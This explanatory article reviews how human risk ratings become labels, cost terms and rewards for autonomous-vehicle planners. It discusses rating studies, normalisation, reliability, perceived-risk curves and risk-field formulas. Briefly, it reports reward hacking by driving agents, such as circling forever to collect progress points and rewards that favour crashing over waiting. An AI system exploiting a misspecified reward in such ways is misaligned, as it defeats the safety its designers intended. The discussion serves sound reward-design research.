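# Human Risk Ratings as Training Labels and Rewards for Autonomous Vehicle Planning

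## From a human risk judgement to a driving objective

A human risk rating is a person's answer to a question such as "how dangerous did that feel, from 1 to 5?" Researchers who build autonomous vehicles collect these ratings from drivers, passengers, cyclists and people watching video clips, and use them to train the software that chooses where the car goes next. As in one method of training chatbots, people judge examples, a network learns to predict their judgements, and the predictions then shape the system's behaviour. In driving, however, how dangerous a situation feels can differ from how dangerous it is, so a car that feels safe may still be dangerous, and vice versa.

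### What a planner does

The planner is the part of the driving software that chooses the vehicle's own trajectory. A trajectory is a path with timing: *SparseDriveV2* (2026) writes it as a list of positions at fixed time steps. Many current planners generate a batch of candidate trajectories and then pick one. Zhao, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *RiSE-Drive*, lay out the usual steps. Cameras feed a network that proposes candidates, 64 of them in their set-up. A scoring network then predicts several sub-scores for each candidate τ, for things like avoiding collisions, making progress and riding smoothly, and a weighted sum turns these into one number:

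u(τ) = λ₁s₁(τ) + λ₂s₂(τ) + …

The car executes the candidate with the highest u, and a moment later it plans again.

Engineers call an objective a score or reward when larger is better and a cost when smaller is better. A cost is a reward multiplied by −1 (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*). Either way, whoever sets the sub-scores and the weights determines how the car drives.

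### Objective and perceived risk

Objective risk is the probability of a harmful event, often multiplied by its severity, regardless of how anyone perceives it. Perceived risk, or subjective risk, is how dangerous the situation feels to a person. *ROADSCENE2VEC* (Malawade, Yu and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar distinction between objective risk, which comes from accident statistics, and subjective risk, which comes from the driver's mind.

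A car that passes a cyclist at 30 km/h with half a metre to spare almost never hits the rider, and a collision at that speed would do less harm than one at 80 km/h. The rider may still be frightened. In *Real vs. simulated*, Strelow cites earlier research in which such passes felt "very scary" even without a collision.

Rasch, Moll and colleagues (2022) measured how risky overtaking feels to cyclists and how uncomfortable it feels to drivers in *Drivers’ and cyclists’ safety perceptions in overtaking maneuvers*. Eight young men rode instrumented bicycles on rural roads near Valencia and pressed one of five buttons for each overtaking car, from green (very low risk) to black (very high). Separately, 18 drivers on a Swedish airfield overtook a robot cyclist and rated their own discomfort from 1 to 7. The cyclists' risk ratings rose as clearance shrank and as the car's speed increased. The study's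 median coefficients give an average rider roughly a 1% chance of rating the risk 3 or higher out of 5 when a car passes at 30 km/h with 1.5 metres of clearance, and a 43% chance at half a metre. These percentages are only illustrative, because most of the recorded passes were faster and wider, averaging 69 km/h and 1.88 metres.

Oncoming cars made the drivers uncomfortable, but their discomfort showed no clear dependence on clearance or speed. Drivers and cyclists each reacted, reasonably, to the crash most likely to hurt them, so a planner trained only on ratings from inside the car could learn very little about the risk to the cyclist. A Queensland survey, *Passing distance, speed and perceived risks to the cyclist and driver*, supports this. The 240 cyclists who judged its 24 video clips of passing cars were more likely than the 71 non-cyclists to call a pass unsafe for the rider.

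Felt risk can also be lower than actual risk. Monash University's *Perception vs reality* describes 72 virtual-reality rides during which researchers monitored cyclists' brain activity. Riders often felt relief once a car had passed, even though the vehicles behind it still posed a danger.

### Three routes from a rating to behaviour

Suppose the rider rates the half-metre pass a 3 and a 1.5-metre pass a 1. These ratings can influence how the car drives by serving as labels, a cost term or a reward.

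**As a label.** A network f with adjustable parameters θ sees the scene x and learns to reproduce the rating y:

choose θ to minimise the sum of (f(x; θ) − y)² over all rated scenes

If the network outputs 1.8 for the close pass, the error is (1.8 − 3)² = 1.44, and training pushes the output upwards. This gives the car an estimate of the rating a rider would give, but does not yet change how it drives. Malawade and colleagues take this approach, but train a classifier instead of predicting a number. Their annotation tool lets people score a driving clip from 1 to 5 and can average several people's scores. A network then learns to sort clips into risky and safe. On one set of real-road clips, their best network agreed with the human labels 87% of the time, but only about 17% of those clips were risky, so a program that always answered "safe" would have agreed about 83% of the time. The test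 did not check the human labels against crashes.

**As a cost term.** The predicted rating R(τ) joins the planner's other concerns, and the planner picks the trajectory with the smallest total:

J(τ) = delay(τ) + w · (R(τ) − 1)

Suppose the car can squeeze past now with no delay, or wait five seconds and pass wide. Squeezing past has a penalty of 2w, and waiting has a penalty of 5. With w = 1 the car squeezes past (2 against 5), and with w = 3 it waits (6 against 5). The weight w is the number of seconds the car will give up to spare the rider one point on the scale. The outcome depends on both the rider's rating of 3 and the engineer's choice of w.

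*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) uses a weighted risk term of this form, but calculates risk as expected collision severity instead of using human ratings. In 683 simulated scenarios, when the planner considered risk from other road users' perspectives as well as the car's, the risk cost fell by 8% to 22% for each of the other road users and rose by 7% to 9% for the car.

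**As a reward.** In reinforcement learning an agent drives many practice episodes, usually in a simulator, and training makes the actions that led to high totals more frequent. The rating enters at each time step t:

maximise the expected sum of γᵗ · (task rewardₜ − w · (Rₜ − 1))

The discount γ is just below 1, so later rewards count for slightly less. With w = 3, a step rated 3 loses the agent 6 points, and over thousands of practice passes it squeezes through less often. An engineer can change a weight in a cost function overnight, but changing the weight in a reward means training again, because the reward has already shaped the network's parameters. The agent also explores widely, and if the predicted rating is wrongly low in some odd situation, training will steer the agent towards that situation. Knox and colleagues describe the classic loophole, in which an agent circles forever to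 collect points for progress and never reaches its destination.

### Why ask people at all

There are too few crashes to rely on as a training signal, although they are the obvious one. The US road-safety agency's announcement, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*, puts the 2025 rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, or about one per 91 million miles. Less severe crashes are more common but still rare. In *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) point out that a crash record labels the whole sequence as dangerous without showing when the danger grew. Without using human ratings, they rank moments within dangerous sequences by how the event developed, rank dangerous events above ordinary ones, and add comparisons from simple physics. The shortage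 of crashes is therefore a reason to look for other evidence, but human ratings are only one option.

A driving objective can also be a hand-written formula. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) sorts the usual terms into safety, comfort, progress and traffic rules. *Mosaic* (2026) uses a formula of this kind for planning. A plan that scores zero on any of three safety measures gets a total of zero, and a weighted average of time to collision, progress and comfort ranks the remaining plans.

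Some hand-written rewards favour dangerous driving. Knox and colleagues took nine from published work and used them to compare a drive that crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine rewards scored the crash higher. None required safer driving than the researchers' estimate for a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) explains how a reward can favour a crash. An agent stuck behind an obstacle loses a little reward for every moment it waits, and eventually those losses exceed the one-off penalty for hitting the obstacle. Omissions also cause problems, since a reward that ignores the passenger's experience does not penalise violent acceleration. All eight teams that told Knox and colleagues about their design process had tuned their rewards by trial and error.

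Still, people can write better formulas. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-Aware Reward Shaping of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Autonomous Driving*, added penalties for risky driving and reported an advantage in simulation for several kinds of agent. The 2025 reward from Abouelazm and colleagues surrounds other vehicles and obstacles with a "risk field", a penalty that fades with distance. Considering sideways distance alone, for vehicles travelling the same way, their published parameters give:

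penalty = [(gap / 0.5 m)² + 1]⁻⁴

The penalty is 1 at contact and about 0.06 at half a metre. A separate term depends on speed. Adding the risk terms cut collisions from 35.5% of episodes to 19.6% in moderate simulated traffic, and from 62.7% to 38.8% in the densest traffic. Departures from the road rose from 0.2% to 7.3% in moderate traffic and from none to 12.8% in the densest. These results are not good enough for real roads, but the drop in collisions is large and required no human ratings. A reward built from human ratings should therefore be compared with a formula like this one rather than with a bare crash penalty. Raters might add information that the formula lacks. Its distance term, which was never meant for bicycles, makes half a metre nearly harmless, and the riders in Valencia would probably consider that gap more dangerous.

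Perceived risk also affects whether people accept automated driving. *A new computational perceived risk model for automated vehicles* (2023) links the risk people feel when the automation drives inappropriately to lower trust, unnecessary interventions and refusal to use the system. *Predicting Driver's Perceived Risk* (2025) argues for assessing both perceived and objective risk, since a driver's perception may not match the objective danger. A rating can be wrong about the risk of a crash and still measure the passenger's comfort almost directly.

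### Scores and comparisons

The simplest way to collect a judgement is a scalar rating, one number per situation. But people use scales differently, and the step from 1 to 2 need not equal the step from 4 to 5. In the Valencia data, the typical difference between riders (one standard deviation in the fitted model) affected ratings as much as 0.7 metres of clearance did, although part of that difference may be due to the riders meeting different cars.

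A pairwise comparison asks only which of two drives is better, or which is riskier. Both Knox and colleagues and Li and colleagues consider this easier than giving a calibrated number. The usual way to turn choices back into scores is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which gives each item a hidden score r and sets

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the wide pass scores 1.39 and the close pass scores 0, the model predicts that people prefer the wide pass 4 times out of 5, because the odds are e^1.39 to e^0, or about 4 to 1. Training estimates the scores from people's choices. If 80 of 100 people chose the wide pass, the best-fitting difference in scores is ln(80/20), or about 1.39. A network that outputs such scores for cases nobody has judged is a reward model, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents fitting scores to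 choices as the canonical way to build one. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) applies this method to driving. Its network assigns a reward to every step and is trained so that the total rewards for each drive fit annotators' choices of the more ethically appropriate drive.

Only differences between scores matter in this model. Scores of 101.39 and 100 fit the same choices as well as 1.39 and 0, so we can tell from them which pass is better, but not whether either is acceptable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a reward model as a proxy and warns against reading its raw output as an absolute value. A planner that only ranks candidates doesn't need a zero point. In reinforcement learning, an arbitrary zero point can distort what the planner learns, because adding a positive constant to the reward at every step favours longer drives, while a negative constant favours shorter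 ones.

### Testing on paper and testing on the road

Open-loop testing compares a planned trajectory with a reference and stops there. The car never carries out the plan. A common measure is average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between the planned positions p and the reference positions p* over T time steps:

ADE = (1/T) · Σ ‖pₜ − p*ₜ‖

Suppose the reference driver passes the cyclist at 1.5 metres. Plan A keeps the same timing but is only half a metre from the cyclist at two of five time steps, so its ADE is (0 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/5 = 0.4 metres. Plan B keeps the full 1.5 metres but drives more slowly, falling 1, 2, 3, 4 and then 5 metres behind the reference. Its ADE is 3 metres, more than seven times worse than Plan A's, even though Plan A is the frightening one.

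That is one reason to score plans in other ways. The NAVSIM benchmarks, as Zhao and colleagues describe them, score safety, progress and rule compliance instead of just closeness to a reference. Waymo's public benchmark is still open-loop but compares each plan with trajectories that human raters have scored. Closed-loop testing lets the vehicle drive, so its surroundings change and early mistakes have later consequences. RiSE-Drive scored 94.2 on the first NAVSIM benchmark, where human driving scores 94.8, and averaged 39.5 on HUGSIM, a closed-loop benchmark. The two scales differ, so the scores can't be compared directly, but the second would have been hard to predict from the first.

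### What counts as a human risk label

The literature uses similar words for quite different data. The button presses in Valencia are ratings of felt risk, meaning how dangerous something seemed to the person rating it. *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* (2025) also uses ratings of this kind. Ratings of driving quality cover more than safety. Waymo's raters score whole trajectories from 0 to 10, and a low score could reflect danger, timidity or a broken traffic rule. Anyone who trains a planner on such scores and calls the result "risk-aware" is assuming that the raters were judging risk.

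Some models of "perceived risk" use no human ratings. Abouelazm and colleagues leave following distance out of their comfort term because, they write, perceived risk is "extensively addressed" by their risk field. They aligned that field's parameters with an existing safety framework, without using human ratings. The term fits other formulas better. The driving risk field, an earlier model that *A new computational perceived risk model for automated vehicles* discusses, drew on drivers' subjective ratings and on how they steered.

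## Experiments that collect risk ratings and turn them into labels

A network that predicts felt risk needs a target value for every training example, but people's raw ratings rarely provide one directly. Raters use the scale differently and disagree with each other, and a single rating often has to cover several seconds of driving. How researchers handle these problems changes what the label means.

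### Ten annotators and a cut-off

Yurtsever, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Risky Action Recognition in Lane Change Video Clips using Deep Spatiotemporal Networks*, trained a network to recognise dangerous lane changes. They used 860 clips, each about ten seconds long, from a camera that filmed the road ahead as eleven drivers changed lanes on an expressway in Nagoya, Japan. Ten annotators scored every clip from 1 (safest) to 5 (most risky). The researchers normalised each annotator's scores, averaged the ten results for each clip, and labelled the riskiest 5% (43 clips) "risky" and the other 817 "safe".

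The simplest way to normalise is to subtract each rater's own average. Suppose two raters watch the same four clips:

| | Clip 1 | Clip 2 | Clip 3 | Clip 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Rater B | 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| A after subtracting 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| B after subtracting 3 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 2 | 0 |

The two raters' scores are now identical. This is an improvement if B just uses higher numbers for the same feeling. But B may have found all four clips more frightening, in which case the subtraction removes a real difference. Dividing by each rater's standard deviation would also remove differences in how widely they spread their scores.

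The 5% cut-off fixes the number of risky clips before anyone has watched one. Suppose twenty clips show careful drivers, and the raters give nineteen of them a 1 and the other a 2. The clip rated 2 is the riskiest 5%, so it is labelled risky. If another twenty clips show reckless drivers and get nineteen 4s and one 5, only the 5 is labelled risky, and all the 4s are labelled safe. A network trained on both sets would learn that a clip rated 2 is risky and a clip rated 4 is safe. The labels still rank clips correctly within each set, but like pairwise choices, they can't show whether any of the lane changes are acceptable.

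The best network in the Nagoya study used an existing image model to colour in the cars and trucks in each frame, then processed the frames in sequence. It reached an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.937. AUC is the probability that the network scores a random risky clip higher than a random safe one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Accuracy would have been misleading because a program that labelled every clip safe would be right 95% of the time. The 0.937 is a rough figure, because each test used a tenth of the clips, with only four or five risky ones, and the researchers used the same tests to choose the best number of frames.

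Yu, Malawade and colleagues (2020), in *Scene-Graph Augmented Data-Driven Risk Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Decisions*, used a fixed cut-off instead. Annotators scored clips of lane changes from −2 (safest) to 2 (highly risky), and the researchers labeled a clip risky if its average score was above zero. This lets the share of risky clips vary, and in one set of 271 simulated lane changes it was about 30%. But the labels also depend on how nervous the annotators are. For example, a clip that averages −0.2 is labeled safe, but it would have been labeled risky if every annotator had scored it half a point higher.

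Their method first turns each frame into a scene graph, which records objects and the relations between them, such as "this car is in the left lane" or "that car is within 10 feet". A neural network then learns which sequences of graphs go with risky labels. On 1,043 simulated clips, the method was right 95.8% of the time, compared with 91.4% for the method of Yurtsever and colleagues. At least some of the simulated clips end in a collision, which should be easier to recognise than a close call.

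In the more demanding test, the models trained on simulated clips and then classified 571 real ones. The scene-graph network averaged 87.8% accuracy and the older, pixel-based method 70.3%. If risky clips were as rare among these real clips as in Malawade and colleagues' real-road set, always answering "safe" would score about 83%. The scene-graph network clearly transferred better than the older method, but it may be only slightly more accurate than always answering "safe".

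### How many raters a label needs

de Winter, Hoogmoed and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting perceived risk of traffic scenes using computer vision*, criticised earlier work for relying on panels of eight to 14 people without checking how reliable their scores were. They recruited a much larger crowd online. After they removed duplicates and careless responses, 1,378 people from many countries had each rated about 100 dashcam photographs, out of a pool of 210 taken around Karlsruhe in Germany. The question was how risky they would judge the situation as a driver, from 0 (no risk) to 10 (extreme risk).

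The researchers split the crowd in half and found that the two halves' average ratings of the photographs correlated at 0.98, so a second crowd would give almost the same averages. But a single person's ratings correlated with the crowd's at only 0.41 on average.

These two figures fit together, and they allow a rough estimate for smaller panels. If one rater correlates 0.41 with the crowd, two raters should correlate with each other at about ρ = 0.41², or 0.17. The usual formula for the reliability of an average of n raters is:

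reliability = nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Each half of the crowd supplied about 326 ratings per photograph. For n = 326 the formula gives 0.985, close to the measured value, and for n = 10 it gives 0.67. This suggests that with ten raters, a good part of the variation in the labels could be chance. It isn't a direct estimate for the Nagoya labels, because ten people watching lane-change videos may agree better than ten people looking at photographs.

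A reliable average can still mislead a planner. De Winter and colleagues predicted the crowd's ratings from the number of people in the picture and the average size of the other road users in it, with a correlation of 0.62. Adding the camera car's speed raised the correlation to 0.75, with higher speeds predicting lower perceived risk. The raters couldn't see the speed, but they could see whether the road was open, where people drive fast, or crowded, where people drive slowly. The pattern makes sense as a description of roads, but a planner that treated it as causal would speed up to lower its predicted risk.

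### From clip ratings to a risk curve

A car that follows too closely for six seconds can get the same risk rating as one that causes a single brief fright. *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* tries to infer how perceived risk changed over time, using ratings from a large online sample.

The researchers recruited licensed drivers in 2023 through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. After they excluded people who didn't finish, or who finished faster than the videos could play, 2,164 remained, mostly Europeans, with an average age of 31. Participants watched computer-generated videos from inside an automated car on a motorway. The videos showed 105 scripted events of four types: the car ahead braked hard, another car merged in front and then braked hard, a neighbouring car changed lanes towards the automated car, or the automated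 car itself merged into dense traffic. Within each type the researchers varied details such as the starting gap, which could be 5, 15 or 25 metres.

Each event lasted 30 or 36 seconds and was divided into six-second clips. After every clip, participants rated its most dangerous moment on a slider from 0 to 10. Each person did this for 16 events, and the researchers collected 141,628 ratings in total. The events add up to about 55 minutes, but the researchers describe the ratings as covering 236 hours because they count each clip once for every person who rated it.

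The 16 events contained 84 clips, so 2,164 people should have produced about 182,000 ratings. Most of the missing 22% were presumably dropped in a further screening step. For each event, the researchers excluded a person's ratings if they correlated below 0.3 with the group's average pattern across the clips. This removes ratings from people who clicked at random, but also from people who felt the danger at a different time, so the remaining raters agree partly because the researchers selected them for agreement.

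The size of the gap affected the ratings far more than the other settings did. In the hard-braking events, the gap's effect size (η², roughly the share of variation it explains) was 0.32, compared with 0.02 for speed and 0.006 for how hard the car ahead braked. The braking figure is low partly because braking only affects the later clips. People may also have underrated hard braking because they were at a computer and couldn't feel their own car slowing down.

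**How the curve is built.** The researchers assume that behind the ratings lies a hidden curve r(t), the risk a person felt at each moment t. They build it from response kernels. A kernel is a standard shape for a single reaction, which starts at zero, rises quickly and fades more slowly:

k(t) is proportional to t^(α−1) · e^(−t/β), scaled so that its peak is 1

The parameters α and β control how quickly the reaction rises and fades, and the researchers estimated them from a separate simulator experiment. The script supplies the time τ at which each reaction begins, such as the moment a car brakes or starts to change lanes. Only the height w of each reaction and the baseline are left to find:

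r(t) = baseline + w₁k₁(t − τ₁) + w₂k₂(t − τ₂) + …

For most event types, the researchers replace the sum with a smoothed maximum so that two overlapping reactions don't add up to an implausibly high peak. Participants rated the worst moment of each clip, so the curve's highest point within a clip should match that clip's rating. A computer adjusts the heights and the baseline until the two match within a small tolerance, while avoiding curves that recover unrealistically fast.

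Suppose the car ahead brakes 8 seconds into an event, and someone rates the first three clips 1, 5 and 4. A kernel with α = 2 and β = 2 seconds peaks two seconds after it starts. With a baseline of 1 and a height of 4, the curve stays at 1 until second 8 and rises to 5 at second 10. It falls to 3.9 by second 12, when the third clip begins, and to 1.4 by the end of that clip. The highest points in the three clips are 1, 5 and 3.9, so a single reaction explains all three ratings. However, the rater never reported a peak at second 10. That timing comes from the script and the assumed shape of the curve, and the researchers warn against using their curves to study exactly when peaks occur within a clip.

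**Peak and sustained risk.** With a curve, researchers can calculate the average risk during a clip as well as the peak. In the example, the second clip peaks at 5 but averages about 3.2. The researchers give a real pair from the hard-braking events. The clip of close following has a peak and an average of 5.4, while the clip of the car ahead braking has a peak of 5.1 and an average of 2.8. The peaks are nearly equal, but the first clip has almost twice as much total risk.

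Psychologists have found that an experience's most striking moments have a disproportionate influence on how people judge it afterwards, while its length has little, an effect called duration neglect. The researchers consider their results consistent with this effect, but they had asked for the most dangerous moment, so participants who ignored duration were following instructions. Whatever the cause, if a planner's cost function depends only on peak ratings, it penalizes tailgating for a minute no more than tailgating for a second.

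The kernel shapes came from *Modelling perceived risk and trust in driving automation* (He, Stapel and colleagues, 2022). In the study, 25 drivers in a Delft simulator supervised a car that steered itself and controlled its own speed. The drivers pressed a sensor on the steering wheel harder when they felt less safe, and a row of lights showed them how much risk they were reporting. They also gave a spoken rating after each event, and the pressure readings matched these ratings well.

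The researchers tested the method on nine simulator events that they hadn't used to set the kernel shapes. In all nine, a car merged and then braked. From each 18-second pressure recording, they kept only the highest value in each six-second stretch, as an online rater would have reported it, plus the first and last values. They then rebuilt the curve from those five numbers. The root mean square error averaged 0.29 points on the 0–10 scale, and the rank correlation, which is 1 when two curves put all moments in the same order of risk, averaged 0.72. In one event the correlation wasn't significant because the ratings hardly changed. Its error was 0.27, about the same as the others, so a small error alone doesn't prove that the rebuilt curve has the right shape.

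This is good evidence that the method can fill in a curve when given the right peaks. It doesn't show that people watching clips at home feel what people in a simulator feel, because the peaks and the full curves came from the same 25 people. Online raters also never reported the start and end values. The other three event types were not checked this way.

### Predicting the curve from the cars' motion

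The researchers next trained a network to predict the curve from 18 measurements, such as speeds, gaps and accelerations, and the average of each over the previous five seconds. Before training, they stretched or compressed the curves for each event type according to how dangerous participants considered that type in general. The training target therefore combines the clip ratings with a broader judgement about the event type.

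On events it had not seen, the network had an average error of 0.51 points and an average correlation of 0.81 with the curve. Two formula-based models, PCAD and the driving risk field, had errors of 1.62 and 2.12 even after the researchers fitted them to the same training data.

Most of the unseen events had close neighbours in the training set, though, because they came from the same grid of gaps, speeds and braking levels. In a harder test, the researchers left out one whole event type at a time. Median errors were between 0.42 and 0.55, a good result compared with 0.45 in the ordinary test. Adding ten examples of the missing type then cut the error from 0.43 to 0.26 for merging and braking, but only from 0.52 to 0.47 for hard braking. All four event types take place on a motorway, so these tests don't measure how well the network would do with a cyclist or at a junction.

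The researchers used Shapley values, which divide each prediction into contributions from the individual inputs, to find out which measurements the network relied on. A smaller gap, a higher speed and a greater need to brake all tended to raise the predicted risk. During an event, "conflict" cues such as relative speed and required braking accounted for 40% of the total contribution when risk was high but steady, and 59% when it was high and rising. As risk fell, the gap and the vehicles' speeds became more important again.

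Shapley values describe how the network estimates risk, which may differ from how passengers judge it. If the two match, a car that has just braked hard might reassure passengers faster by opening up a larger gap. The kernel method also starts each rise at a scripted moment, often when a vehicle brakes or changes lanes. The conflict cues jump at the same time, so the labeling method may have caused part of the shift.

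### Labels only where raters agree

*Predicting Driver's Perceived Risk* used 20 raters and kept only the moments on which they agreed, whereas a study with 2,000 raters can remove most of the individual noise by averaging. The participants, 15 men and five women with Chinese driving licences, watched 74 minutes of real driving on three screens that showed the view ahead, to the sides and in the mirrors. While watching, they rated risk by holding down a key from 1 (no risk) to 5 (high risk), and the video stopped if they let go.

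For each moment, the researchers calculated the share of participants who had pressed the most common key. They accepted a rating of 1 only if 90% agreed, a 2 if 75% agreed and a 3 if 65% agreed. They merged the rare 4s and 5s into one level and accepted it at 60%. Of 4,446 moments, about one per second, 775 passed. Participants agreed easily that nothing was happening, but they seldom agreed that there was "almost no risk" (level 2), where only 52 of 2,013 moments passed.

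The researchers applied semi-supervised learning to the remaining moments in the training data. They trained a network on the accepted labels and used it to predict labels for the others. They added the most confident predictions to the training data, trained again, and repeated this five times. They discarded any moments that were still uncertain at the end.

The final network was 87.91% accurate on a test set of mostly artificial examples. The set originally contained 218 accepted moments, of which 184 were at level 1, so always answering "no risk" would have been right 84% of the time. To balance the levels, the researchers blended real examples into artificial ones until each of the four levels had 184, for a total of 736 test cases, 518 of them artificial. All 184 cases at the highest level came from six real moments, and the network got 75% of those cases right. Accuracy here means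 choosing the same level as most raters, on moments where the raters agreed and on artificial variants of those moments.

The researchers also report that their training method improved accuracy by 20 percentage points. The baseline of 67.79% is for ordinary training, measured on the original test set, which included the disputed moments. Some of the improvement probably comes from the easier new test, which leaves out those moments even though a car on the road would still have to handle them.

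### Differences between people

Some disagreement between raters reflects lasting differences between people, not noise that it makes sense to discard. Yang, Huang and Hu (2025) tried to use those differences in *Research on a Driver's Perceived Risk Prediction Model Considering Traffic Scene Interaction*. They asked 42 people to rate the risk in 24 minutes of driving video from 0 to 4, and sorted the 40 with valid data into four groups by gender, age, driving experience and driving style. One network trained on everyone's ratings reached an AUC of 0.895, while separate networks for the four groups averaged 0.949. This suggests that similar drivers give similar ratings. However, splitting the data could change the score by itself, so a comparison with four random groups of the same size would make the result more convincing. The participants also had only one to six years of driving experience,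 a narrow range for studying its effect.

Larger samples give less support for such groupings. Among the 1,378 people in the photograph study, age, gender and mileage were almost unrelated to a person's average rating (correlations below 0.06). The average ratings of people who drove less than once a month correlated at 0.96 with those of people who drove more often. He and colleagues found that women perceived more risk than men and that experienced drivers were less sensitive to it, but they called these effects modest, and their sample had only six women. Their simulator events were more dangerous than an ordinary dashcam photograph, so both results could be true, but the evidence for a gender difference is weak.

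Country made more difference, with American participants giving the photographs an average of 3.8 on the ten-point scale and Ukrainians 2.4. The countries differed much less in how they ranked the photographs. Average ratings from Americans correlated 0.82 with those from Russians and Ukrainians, compared with about 0.86 expected for two random groups of those sizes. Normalising each rater's scores would therefore remove most of the national difference, including any real difference in how much risk people will tolerate. *Risk perception* gives two opposite possible explanations for the national difference. Drivers may spot the hazards of their own region more readily, or they may be so used to them that they no longer worry.

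People can also differ in what they react to. Chen, Lan and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying the Individual Differences of Driver’ Risk Perception*, fitted a formula to eight drivers from an earlier simulator experiment. Obstacles had appeared at 77 different positions ahead of a car travelling at 90 km/h, and the drivers said aloud how much steering they thought they needed. In simplified form, the formula for the risk from one possible collision is:

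risk = k · damage · e^(−A·t) · e^(−B·d)

Here t is the time until the closest approach and d is the distance by which the car would miss. Each driver has their own values of k, A and B, and their own limit on how many seconds ahead they look. For a collision four seconds away, a driver with A = 0.3 counts 30% of the potential damage and a driver with A = 0.6 counts 9%. The two drivers could feel the same about an immediate collision and still disagree about when to start braking.

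The drivers could use any numbers they liked, so Chen and colleagues had to rescale each driver's answers separately. The rescaled answers can show how quickly a driver's concern fades with time and distance, but not whether one driver is more worried than another. The question was about steering rather than danger, so treating the answers as perceived risk is the researchers' interpretation.

### Screens, simulators and real roads

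Online studies can show thousands of people the same events, including ones too dangerous to stage. But the viewers have no control over the car, feel no motion and can't be hurt. The researchers in the motorway study therefore recommend using their results to compare moments and situations, not to estimate how much risk passengers would feel in a real car.

Risk ratings can also be harder to interpret for videos than for photographs. If a driver in a video brakes while approaching a crowded crossing, a rater could call it low risk because the driver slowed down, or high risk because of the crowd. De Winter and colleagues chose photographs partly to avoid this ambiguity. But training a planner requires ratings of the driver's response. A rating of the scene alone can show that a crossing is risky, but not whether the driver braked enough.

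People in a simulator can react to events. Drivers in the Delft experiment could brake, and He and colleagues found that braking was a good sign of high perceived risk. They also found that drivers trusted the automation more the second time they went through the events, so a label may depend on how often the rater has seen something similar. The simulator did not move, so drivers again couldn't feel the braking. Continuous ratings can also capture relief after discomfort, which a rating of each clip's worst moment can't. In *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025), 32 people in a simulator reported discomfort in corners and under braking, followed by relief or even positive comfort as the ride continued.

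Studies on real roads expose participants to real consequences. *On-road trust and perceived risk in Level 2 automation* (Stapel, Gentner and Happee, 2022) studied 30 people, with and without experience of automation, driving a Toyota Corolla with driving support. It compared their ratings with their behaviour and bodily signals across traffic conditions, groups of risky events and single events. But researchers can't ask a stranger to cut in five metres ahead at motorway speed, or repeat a chance encounter for the next participant. Road studies are therefore better suited to checking a model's predictions for ordinary driving than to supplying labels for the dangerous situations that matter most in training a planner.

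## Perceived-risk models in trajectory predictors and planning costs

A planner compares dozens of candidate trajectories several times a second, too fast for people to rate each one, so it needs a score that a computer can calculate from positions and speeds. A trained network can supply this score, as in the motorway study, but many engineers prefer an explicit formula because they can see why a score is high. Researchers have compared two such formulas, the driver's risk field and PCAD, with the risk people reported. Several other systems use similarly named formulas that nobody has checked in this way.

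### The driver's risk field

The driver's risk field (DRF) treats perceived risk as the product of how likely a collision seems to the driver and how bad it would be. Kolekar, Petermeijer and colleagues (2021) calculate it in three steps in *A risk field-based metric correlates with driver's perceived risk*.

**The probability field.** The model first predicts where the car will go if the driver holds the steering wheel still. With steering angle δ and a distance L between the axles, the car follows a circle of radius L / tan(δ), or a straight line if δ is zero. Every point ahead then gets a value:

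z = a · exp(−d² / 2σ²)

Here d is how far the point lies to the side of the predicted path. The height a and the width σ depend on s, the distance along the path:

a = p · (s − v·t)²

σ = (m + k·|δ|) · s + c

Here v is the car's speed, t is how many seconds ahead the driver looks, and the other letters are constants. In the test-track study, p was 0.04, t was 3 seconds, m was 0.0055 and c was 0.75 metres.

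If the car drives straight at 10 m/s (36 km/h), the field fades to zero 30 metres ahead. On the path itself, the value is 4 at 20 metres and 16 at 10 metres. At 10 metres ahead, the value drops to 7.4 one metre to the side of the path and 0.7 two metres to the side. If the car speeds up to 15 m/s, the value on the path 10 metres ahead rises from 16 to 49, so an object there counts about three times as much. Most of these values are well above 1, so they are relative weights and not probabilities in the usual sense.

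Steering makes the field wider, which raises the risk of taking a sharp bend fast. The constant k differs between the inside and outside of the bend, so the model can cut corners as many people do.

The severity field is a map that assigns a cost to every patch of ground. On the test track, the cost was 0 for the road, 250 for the oncoming lane, 500 for the ground beside the road and 5,000 for a parked car.

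**The product.** The model multiplies the two fields at every point of a grid and adds up the results:

risk = Σ z(x, y) · cost(x, y)

An area covered by a parked car therefore counts ten times as much as the same area would if it were covered by grass. The field also covers the roadside, so an object outside the lane can raise the score. That object would not affect a measure such as the time until the car crosses the lane marking.

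The shape of the field comes from the simulator experiment with 77 obstacle positions that Chen and colleagues also used, so human answers shaped the formula, although they were about steering rather than danger. An earlier driver model used the field as a cost function and predicted human driving in seven kinds of scenario, but this did not show whether the score matched what people felt.

### A test with real drivers

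Kolekar and colleagues tested this in a Nissan Leaf on a test track in Japan. They searched for constants that made the model drive like a test driver, using the average of five laps. They did not use reports of felt risk to choose the constants, so the later comparison with such reports was an independent test.

Eight male Nissan test drivers drove five laps themselves and, on another day, sat behind the wheel for 12 automated laps. They thought aloud instead of using a hand-held or foot-operated rating device because Nissan's safety committee wanted them to be able to take over at any moment. The researchers divided the track into nine sectors with bends, one with a van parked outside the lane, and two with junctions. They marked a sector as risky if the driver took control or said something like "scary" or "close to the curb", and as not risky if the driver was silent.

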